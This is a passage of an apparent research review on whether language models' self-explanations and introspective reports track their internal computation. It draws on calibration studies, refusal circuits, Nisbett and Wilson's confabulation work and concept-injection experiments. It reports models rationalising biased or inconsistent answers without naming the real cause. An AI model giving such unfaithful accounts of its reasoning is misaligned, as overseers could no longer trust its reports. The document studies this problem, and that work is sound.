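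When people do the grading, their own views can affect the grades too. Perez and Long point out that developers might deliberately reward statements that match their beliefs about AI consciousness. They add that the bias can also be accidental, as when training a romantic chatbot to appeal to its users rewards claims of emotion. Preference optimisation may also change whether a model can detect tampering with its activations, but better detection wouldn't by itself make the model's explanations true.

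In reasoning training, the model gets the reward for answering 95, and an explanation the user asks for later doesn't affect that reward. But the chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it, so training reinforces intermediate text that leads to correct answers, whether or not that text describes what happens inside the network.

In this stage, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from text it generated itself. It would earn more reward if it could detect an unreliable step in its work and redo it, so some kinds of self-monitoring could develop. But the reward would be for catching the mistake, and a model could do that by rereading its text as any other reader would.

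### Calibrated probabilities and stated confidence

Training has some connection to a model's internal states, which the argument so far has ignored. The clearest example is confidence. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why next-token training should produce calibration.

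Consider questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. For simplicity, suppose that each question has just two possible answers. The average loss is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered its probability to 60%, the loss would be

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.673$$

Training can therefore reduce the loss by correcting the overconfidence. A model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so it has to lower the probability of all of them together. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that to do so, the network must have information about which answer it is likely to give, and how likely, before it has written any of it. It doesn't need information about which answer is correct. The information it needs is about the model itself, and using it lowers the ordinary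 loss.

They prove that calibration is equivalent to having no available improvement of this kind. They assume, plausibly, that pretraining finds all the easy improvements, and the experiments are consistent with this. Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and chain of thought each broke the calibration. The chain-of-thought result fits the theory because a model that still has to work out its answer can't easily predict it in advance.

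To measure this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and counted how often each meaning came up, so the model never had to state its confidence. Turning calibrated probabilities into an accurate statement of confidence is a separate step, and *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* suggests that models may need training for it.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how a model takes this step, mainly using trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model's stated confidence was moderately informative. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

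The model might compute its confidence only when someone asks for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. Alternatively, it might compute it while finishing the answer and store it for later. To distinguish these, Kumaran and colleagues concentrated on the line break straight after the answer. At that position the model has not yet processed the request for a confidence rating, since a transformer can't use later tokens. They ran several interventions:

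- Adding a direction for high or low confidence to the activations at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention at the colon where the model states its confidence worked best later, in layers 30 to 35.
- Replacing the line break's activations with those from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Using activations from another high-confidence question didn't produce this shift.
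- Blocking attention between positions showed that the information goes from the answer to the line break and then on to the colon. The colon doesn't work it out again from the question and answer.

This is good evidence that the model retrieves its stated confidence from an internal signal instead of making it up afterwards. The signal also explains differences in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities don't explain. The signal may not be the only source of that confidence, because restoring the line break's activations after corrupting the answer only partly restored the original confidence.

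Even so, such a confidence report doesn't explain how the model reached the answer. Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the last position before the answer, where the network computes the answer's first token, and this had no effect on stated confidence. They conclude that confidence comes from evaluating how well the answer fits the question. A person can likewise be sure that a name is right without knowing how it came to mind.

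Singh and colleagues are sceptical about calling any of this introspection. They point out that a system's confidence can track its accuracy even if the system uses only the evidence that went into the answer and doesn't represent its own state. Kumaran and colleagues found that the signal goes beyond token probabilities, which makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely. A broader version could still be right, because an internal measure of how well "Paris" fits a question about France could be about Paris and France rather than the model.

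### How training links "I don't know" to a signal

Training a model to decline some questions creates another link between words and internal states. In the study that traced 36+59, published in its online series Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is made up, or at least unfamiliar to the model. When Haiku continued the text without the chat format, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. Pretraining rewards naming a sport here, because a sentence about the sport someone plays usually goes on to name one. In the chat format, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

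Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format switches these on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes wrote words suggesting uncertainty.

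Much of this mechanism seems to come from pretraining. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in a pretrained model's activations that distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it can't. Changing the same directions in the chat version of that model made it refuse questions about known people and films, or invent details about unknown ones. Fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing familiarity signal to the words of a refusal.

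Fine-tuning can connect the familiarity signal to the model's response when the training examples decline questions about people the model doesn't know. The target response then varies with the question, and the signal helps predict it, so using the signal lowers the loss. When the model is trained on explanations of addition, the target text describes carrying regardless of which circuit the network uses, so a signal about the circuit wouldn't help predict that text.

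A useful internal signal isn't enough either if the text contains another clue that works as well. Singh and colleagues show this with a task in which a model sees examples labelled according to its own activations and has to label new ones. Earlier researchers had taken success at this task as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer processes them. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When the team derived the labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, to remove any connection with meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

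A familiar name can apparently activate the known-entity circuit even when Haiku can't answer the question correctly. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. Several of the features for known people and answers were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline that question too.

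The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by large amounts to get these effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

Haiku's admission of ignorance is partly grounded, because its decision to decline depends on an internal signal. But the wording of its apology, "I cannot find a definitive record", suggests that it searched some records. The circuit contains no search, only a default to decline that nothing suppressed. Training connected the signal to the choice of response, but Haiku's description of how it reached that response could still come from the way people write apologies.

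### Shared weights

The same weights produce both answers and explanations, so training may lead a network to use the same computation for both. If a circuit already represents the last digit of a sum, the network can learn to use it to predict an explanation that mentions that digit, without forming another circuit. Haiku's statement that 6+9=15 could have come from a reused circuit, although nobody has traced its origin.

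In a few experiments, models have learned to report accurately without any training on reports. Atkinson and colleagues trained their models only on choices for the fictional characters, never on stating preferences. Early in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its choices already followed the intended preferences fairly well (correlation 0.82), but the preferences it stated matched those its choices revealed only weakly (0.25). With further training on choices, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. When reports were more accurate, choosing and reporting also shared more components.

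The smaller models in the same family eventually chose about as well as the 32B model, but they didn't learn to report their preferences accurately. In the 4B and 8B models, stated preferences even ended up negatively correlated with choices. Training on choices therefore didn't determine how accurate the reports would be, as we would expect from the two-network argument. Reports can still become accurate under this training, as they did in the 32B model.

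*Me, Myself, and π* reports a simpler case. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its response would be an arbitrary label from a set of 50. Afterwards the model was better at answering questions it had never seen in training, such as what its first word would be. The test allowed only those 50 words as answers, so the model may have just produced the label it had learned for the question, which would predict the word correctly without describing anything inside the network.

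In both experiments, the models report a preference or a word, and one stored association could produce both the behaviour and the report. A process explanation requires more, because it has to identify the steps the network used and their order.

Perez and Long suggest another way ordinary training might encourage introspection. Models increasingly learn from text that other AI systems wrote, and a model could predict a similar system's text by working out what it would write itself. This has probably become more important since 2023, given how much of Olmo's fine-tuning data came from other models. But this training rewards a model for predicting what a similar system *writes*, including its mistakes. If the earlier system added two numbers using parallel paths but wrote that it carried the 1, the later one lowers its loss by writing the same.

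### Texts about language models

Models also learn from papers and articles about how language models work. Perez and Long would call this *extrospective* evidence, because it comes from outside the model. It can make a model's statements about itself more accurate without giving the model any access to its activations.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one, although it said that "traditional language models" did. Sometimes it answered as if the question were about body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model and so had a temperature setting. At a low setting, it listed the typical features of low- and high-temperature text, compared them with its own replies and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. At a high setting, the same prompt did not produce a correct report. Gemini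 already had the general knowledge about temperature that it needed, but it had to be told that this knowledge applied to its own replies.

The same could happen with arithmetic. Anthropic published its account of Haiku's parallel paths in 2025, so later models may well have it in their training data. If enough texts repeat the account, training will favour explanations that describe combining an estimate with a last digit. Such explanations would be accurate for models that do add this way, but a model that carries the 1 would become more likely to give a false one.

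## Where do the explanations come from?

The training argument does not show what a model relies on when asked to explain an answer that no text has explained before. Psychologists faced a similar question about people, who readily give reasons for choices that had other causes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people infer these reasons from theories about what usually causes such behaviour, much as they would to explain a stranger's behaviour. Language models learn to explain from what people write, so they may draw on the same theories.

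### How well people explain their own choices

In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs and then did a word association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which the experimenters chose because it might bring the detergent Tide to mind. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the share of students who gave the word it was meant to prompt from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

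Those reasons may still have been true. About half of the students who named a target word would presumably have named it anyway, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that other causes may have mattered more. In a study that avoids part of this problem, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so any reason that cited a difference in quality had to be wrong. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

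Nisbett and Wilson think that people in the same culture share causal theories. Some come from explicit rules, such as stopping when the light changes. Others come from experience, or from a resemblance between cause and effect. For example, the knit of a stocking seems like a reason to prefer it, but its position on a table doesn't. Reports based on these theories are right when the theory happens to fit the case.

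Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Participants read the file of a woman applying to work as a counsellor, in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. They rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, the observers, never saw the file and answered only general questions, such as how someone's being attractive would affect their liking for that person. The correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement, were as follows:

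| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where people have clear ideas about what should count. Observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report doesn't demonstrate awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess based only on a general description. This is an early version of the privileged access requirement.

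### When people can report accurately

In the main reply, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can reliably report information they attended to while it is still in memory. A person who talks while solving a problem reports intermediate results from short-term memory. People who never attended to the information, or have since forgotten it, have to infer an answer. In one study Ericsson and Simon cite, people sorting cards gave reasons consistent with their choices on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. This agreement is not conclusive, because a reason invented afterwards could also fit the choice.

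Ericsson and Simon also object that many of the questions in the earlier research did not call for memory. For example, people who were asked why they accepted more electric shock than average could not remember the comparison, because they never saw the other participants. Ericsson and Simon also say that the questions usually came too late, although Nisbett and Wilson say most were asked immediately, often within seconds. Despite these disagreements, both sides accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and many of the intermediate results of their thinking.

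Another reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that the comparison with observers is confounded. A person who introspected would still agree with an observer whose theory was correct, so agreement alone can't rule out introspection. This objection is fair for the intelligence ratings but less convincing for the liking ratings, where participants and observers agreed closely and were both wrong.

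More recent evidence suggests that people can report how they make choices more accurately than earlier studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them only lowered the averages to 0.75 and 0.82.

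The researchers also showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. The participants were more accurate than these observers, which meets the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set. But participants seemed to know less about how they had combined the weights into a choice than about the weights themselves. Many had used shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, and their reports of using them were only weakly related to the estimates of whether they had (standardised slopes of 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights).

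### Four predictions for models

If models explain their answers in the way that Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, four things should follow:

- Explanations should describe the methods and reasons that people give for the task, even where the network works differently.
- Models with different circuits should give similar explanations, because they learned from similar texts.
- An outside model that sees the question and the answer should explain the answer about as accurately as the model that gave it.
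- Explanations should be least accurate where people have no theory of the task.

The comparison with an outside model is the most informative. Textbook language alone doesn't show that a model lacks access to its own processing, because a model with some access might still describe it in familiar terms.

Ericsson and Simon's reply suggests that these predictions should hold best when the model answers in one step, as Haiku did with 95, because it then has no written intermediate results to reread.

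### Familiar reasons and missing causes

Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 and Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud both fit the prediction that models give familiar human explanations. Models also leave out causes that few people would think of. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for example by making (A) the correct option in every worked example, which pushed models towards answering (A). *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that the models generally rationalised their choice without mentioning the bias.

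The order of the options resembles the position of the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss effects of order and position, because these seem absurd as reasons for a judgement. The models in the option-order study are now very old, and researchers have since run similar hint tests on reasoning models.

There are also examples from newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The principle is standard in ethics, but it can't explain both choices. The models answered each version only once, so chance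 may have played a part.

These cases support the prediction but don't test it systematically. To do that, researchers would need to collect many tasks where they already know the network's method differs from the textbook method, then count how often the model describes the textbook method. No published study appears to have done this.

### Does a model know more than an outsider?

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models with outsiders on grammar. They used pairs of sentences with a small difference that makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model's preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ follows from the probabilities it gives them:

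$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also used eight prompts to ask each model about the sentences, for example which was better English. The probabilities of the replies "1" and "2" gave a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$. If a model has privileged access to its knowledge of grammar, its $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ should match its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ better than it matches another model's $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$.

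A better match isn't enough to show privileged access, though, because similar models have similar probabilities and every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues therefore tested 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting weights. A model with privileged access should predict itself better than even these near-copies can predict it.

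They found no such advantage. They analysed the 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. The average correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was not significantly higher than the correlation with a near-copy's probabilities. The correlation with an unrelated model's probabilities was only about 0.03 lower. After adjusting for how similar two models' probabilities were, they found that models' replies matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected. The result was the same among the largest models and in a second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for 4,000 pieces of text. Some of these were strings of random words, so the models could not all agree just because one continuation was correct.

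The models identified the grammatical sentence well above chance with both methods, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. The researchers used these questions because linguists treat people's answers to them as introspective. But the questions were about English, and a model can answer them from general knowledge of grammar without consulting its own probabilities. The result is therefore good evidence that a model's judgements about grammar carry no special information about its probabilities, but weaker evidence about what the model would report if asked about the probabilities themselves.

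Song and colleagues did ask models about themselves in their sampling-temperature study, and the models again had no advantage over outsiders. The models did no better than chance, even though the comparison used only sentences written at clearly low or high temperatures (at most 0.5 or at least 1.5).

The models' mistakes are what we would expect if they were using a causal theory to infer the temperature from the text. High temperatures tend to produce strange text, so the models answer "high" after writing a strange sentence, even when the prompt asked for strangeness. Three of the four models also answered "high" more often after writing about a fictional creature, such as a unicorn, than after writing about elephants. The network never receives the temperature setting, so the experiment mainly shows what models fall back on when the fact they are asked about is not available inside them.

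A simple classifier can sometimes do as well as a model at predicting a property of the model's own activations. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models were given claims that contradict facts they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to learn from labelled examples to sort these claims into three groups, according to how strongly the true and false answers competed in their activations. A simple classifier that received only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well. In one version it scored 50% against 46% for Llama 3 70B, and 57% against 48% for Gemma 3 27B. The comparison was uneven, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, but it shows that the task can be done without access to the activations.

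*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour could do so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. The advantage did not extend to predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would influence their answers. This negative result is more relevant to models' accounts of how they reach their answers, because it concerns what causes an answer.

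The best evidence against the prediction comes from Mayne and colleagues. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected both an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a similar question with at most two attributes changed. It guessed once with the explanation and once without it. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

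$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% scores 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, because it removes 30% of the errors. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Their explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading them.

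Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, but a model could have this advantage without any knowledge of its own processing. Suppose one model has learned that age is the main sign of heart disease, while another has learned to look first at the type of chest pain. If each model's explanations and diagnoses both draw on what it has learned about heart disease, its explanations will predict its own diagnoses better than the other model's explanations would. Lindsey similarly attributes models' success at self-prediction in earlier work to their access to their own learned abstractions, which does not demonstrate explicit awareness of how they process information.

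Nisbett and Wilson's proposal therefore needs a change to fit language models. A model may explain its answer using its own theory of the task, which it learned largely from people but which differs somewhat from other models' theories. Its explanation can then identify the considerations that matter better than an outsider's would and still be wrong about the steps the model took. The predictor test would not detect such errors because its score depends only on the model's answers and explanations.

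### Predictions without a direct test

No published study appears to have asked models with different known circuits to explain the same answer. Addition is an obvious task to use, but the methods found in Haiku, Llama and GPT-J may be closely related, so similar explanations could reflect similar circuits. A better test would be to train two copies of one model to do a task by different methods, then ask both how they did it. If they described the same method, at least one description would be false, and the likely source would be the text both copies learned from.

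The prediction about tasks without a human theory also hasn't been tested directly, and it should be reworded to say that an explanation's accuracy depends on whether the human theory matches what the network does. People have an excellent theory of addition, but Haiku's explanation was wrong because that theory describes a different method from the one Haiku uses. A detailed theory that doesn't match could lead to a more confident error than having no theory.

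Mayne and colleagues report a pattern that doesn't fit the original wording. In an income-prediction task, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the new question changed the person's level of education as when it didn't. For occupation the ratio was about 1.25, while sex, race and age made no difference. People have theories about education and income. The researchers suggest that models struggle to put into words how they use the concepts most relevant to a task. But all seven of their datasets cover familiar matters such as health, work and moral dilemmas, so the study offers no comparison with tasks for which people lack a theory.

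The experiment with the job applicant would be easy to adapt to language models. Researchers could vary several facts in a file, measure how each one changes a model's ratings, and ask the model to report the effects. A second model would estimate the same effects from a general description. Repeating this for ratings with and without clear rules would test how much the reports rely on human theories and whether the first model is more accurate than the second.

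### The assistant as a character

Human theories of a task can't be the only source of what models say about themselves, since people don't introduce themselves as language models. After pretraining, a network can continue text by any kind of writer, and "I" refers to whoever that writer seems to be. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation then teach it to write as one character, a helpful AI assistant. The examples and grades also shape how this character describes itself, as with the 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. Developers can teach the character to claim or deny access to its own workings, just as they can encourage or discourage claims of emotion.

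Before Gemini correctly told Comșa and Shanahan that its temperature was low, it said that as a language model it had no direct access to its internal parameters. The transcript doesn't show where this denial came from. Developers may have trained Gemini to say it, or Gemini may have learned it from texts about language models or from conversations with other assistants.

In this case the denial is true, but a character that always denies access would deny it whatever its network could detect. A trained denial is therefore no better evidence than a trained claim of access. The same applies to broader statements, such as the statement that a model has no inner states.

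The assistant's manner can conflict with human theories of a task. When asked about its creative process, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had read a poem aloud, which an assistant that presents itself as software should not claim. The wording of the question may influence which source dominates, since "creative process" suggests a human writer and "parameter" suggests a machine. Comparing the same model before and after it is trained to write as an assistant would help separate the two sources. If the account of addition comes from human theories, both versions should describe carrying the 1, and only the later one should add remarks about being an AI.

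A learned character can also make some self-descriptions accurate, since the same internal description of a cautious assistant could produce both cautious choices and the statement "I am cautious". But that description would not help the model explain how it reached the answer 95.

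## Can models detect anything about their internal states without training for it?

Most of the tests so far compared a model's statements with what an outsider could work out from the same text. A more direct test changes the model's internal state and leaves the text alone. If the model's report changes to match, the text can't be the reason. In one such test, *concept injection*, researchers add a vector that represents a concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything. Concept injection has produced the strongest evidence that some self-reports are more than reconstructions, but researchers have spent a year arguing over how much it proves.

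### The method and the first results

Lindsey ran the first of these experiments on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. To inject the concept of bread, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply.
2. Do the same for 100 other words and subtract their average. The difference is a vector for what is particular to bread.
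3. Start a new conversation. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, add the vector to the activations.

If $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection, the last step replaces the activations $h_\ell$ at the chosen layer with

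$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The question has the same wording in control trials, where the researcher adds nothing.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to notice a thought, and named the right concept, but didn't name it before making the claim. The order matters because a model with a bread vector in its activations tends to talk about bread even if it hasn't detected the vector. If it mentioned bread first, it could infer from its own odd text that something was wrong.

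At the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way up the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The released models made no false claims of detection in 100 control trials. Given that sample size, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

Lindsey also tested some less interesting explanations. An injection might make a model say "yes" to anything, but the same vectors didn't make it say "yes" more often to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. A model might also claim a detection only because that lets it talk about the injected concept. Lindsey tried a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

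Lindsey describes the ability in the paper's abstract as "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and the results support this. Even at the best setting, four out of five trials failed. Opus 4.1 did better with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" than with other concepts. It did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

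Even a successful reply may be only partly introspective. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model reported a thought about loudness or shouting and described it as "overly intense". The experiment supports the claim that the model detected the injection and identified its topic. Lindsey warns that the other details may be embellishment, which the wording of the prompt probably encourages.

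### Which stage of training produces the ability

Lindsey also tried some base models, which have had pretraining but none of the later stages. They often claimed to detect thoughts in control trials, and none scored above zero once those false positives were subtracted. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, followed this up in open models whose internals they could examine. They scored detection separately from naming the concept:

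$$D = P(\text{claims detection} \mid \text{injection}) - P(\text{claims detection} \mid \text{no injection})$$

A model that answers "yes" half the time in both conditions scores zero. A negative score means the model answers "yes" more often without an injection than with one.

Averaged over 500 concepts, the chat version of Gemma 3 27B claimed a detection in about 38% of trials with an injection and in none of the controls. But the absence of false reports depends on the prompt's exact wording. The researchers numbered the trials from 1 to 10 and found that some higher numbers cause false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably leads Gemma to report a thought about apples. The base version claimed detections in 42.3% of control trials and at about the same rate after injections, so its claims didn't distinguish between the two.

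Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy of the model after each training stage. This let them look for the stage that makes the difference. They also ran their own short training on 5,000 preference pairs. Unless otherwise noted in the table, this training started from the copy published after supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Score $D$ (percentage points) |
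|---|---|
| Official supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official DPO | +9.8 |
| Short DPO | +14.4 |
| Short DPO, preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| Short DPO, preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the rejected responses | −16.2 |
| Short DPO on the base model | +8.4 |

Training has to contrast the preferred response with the rejected one, and in the right direction. Supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred responses from the same pairs left the score negative. Shuffling the preferences brought the score to about zero, and reversing them made it worse than before. A different loss that also widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses worked about as well as DPO (+14.3), so the effect isn't specific to DPO's formula.

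The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Training on any single domain gave a positive score, including code (+8.3) and math (+7.8). So models don't seem to need examples about AI systems or inner states to learn this ability.

Macar and colleagues say they did not identify why post-training has this effect, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility is that contrastive training teaches the model to say "no" more reliably. DPO is the first stage at which OLMo's false positives fall to nearly zero, and it did less for naming the concept. The official DPO model both detected and named the concept in 3.5% of injected trials, compared with 4.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. But a firmer habit of saying "no" would lower the rate of "yes" answers both with and without an injection. A positive score also requires that an injection can override this habit, which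 the habit alone doesn't explain.

The result may not carry over fully to other models. When the researchers applied DPO to the Gemma base model, their best score was +4.6, and one setting gave −4.9. The official chat version scored +38.2, so its developers must have done something else that matters.

These findings are compatible with the argument about training, which allows a detector of internal disturbances to develop as a side effect. But they mean we cannot infer from the loss alone that a model lacks such a detector.

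Later training can also hide the ability. Gemma's activations contain a "refusal direction", a vector that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and helps cause refusals. When Macar and colleagues removed it, detection at a fairly weak injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Removing a random direction of the same size from five models generally did not produce a similar gain. The researchers suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse.

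### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma through features like those used to study how Haiku adds numbers. Two groups of features account for most of the mechanism they could identify.

*Gate* features push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when the activations are undisturbed, and an injection suppresses them. *Evidence carriers* are features in earlier layers, mostly just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the activations move in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. Some carriers are topic-specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others respond to interjections or informal changes of subject.

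A simplified model shows why the network needs two steps. Suppose that carrier $i$ prefers the direction $d_i$, and that its activity after an injection is

$$e_i = \max(0,\ \alpha\, d_i \cdot v)$$

Suppose also that a gate starts at the level $b$ and that each carrier lowers it with weight $w_i$:

$$g = \max\Big(0,\ b - \sum_i w_i e_i\Big)$$

With only one carrier, injecting $v$ might lower the gate, but injecting $-v$ would leave it at $b$. If a second carrier responds to the opposite direction, both injections lower the gate. With enough carriers, almost any disturbance will lower it. Gemma's main gate behaves this way, with activity that peaks when nothing is injected and falls when a vector is injected in either direction.

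Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the top gates to their undisturbed level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected trials into trials without an injection, Gemma claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off all the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled its activity. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones had only a modest effect on detection. The role of attention is still unclear.

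The same interventions separate detecting a concept from naming it. To measure naming alone, Macar and colleagues began Gemma's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, then let Gemma name the topic. Resetting the gates lowered its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than in detection.

This circuit is more elaborate than the rule Singh and colleagues imagined, in which a model reports tampering whenever a hidden state is large enough. The length of a concept's vector hardly predicts whether Gemma detects it. Detection also doesn't depend on a single direction that favours "yes". For two concepts A and B, such a direction could respond to the vector A−B or to B−A, but not to both. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detects well, both vectors triggered a detection 23.3% of the time.

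The circuit adds up signs that something is unusual and produces a "yes" when there are enough of them. It can do this without representing the model's state as a state. The report is therefore grounded in the activations, but it may not meet the stricter second-order condition.

### Detecting a thought and guessing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that a model that says "yes, a thought about bread" has usually noticed only that something is unusual. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models, on 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%, with no false positives, but neither model's rate of correct names ever rose above 14%.

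Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong identifications, 74.8% were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the detector had access to a concept's content, we would expect more near misses, such as "flour" for "bread".

Three further experiments separate detection from identification:

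- The researchers replaced the model's first reply, "Ok.", with the concept they were about to inject. In Qwen this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. Seeing the word alone produced no false positives.
- They stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
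- They counted words. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

All three fit a simple explanation, in which the model first detects a disturbance and then starts to name something, while the injected vector gradually steers the reply towards the right word. Naming the concept would then be an ordinary effect of the injection on the text. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a real signal is followed by an invented account of what it was.

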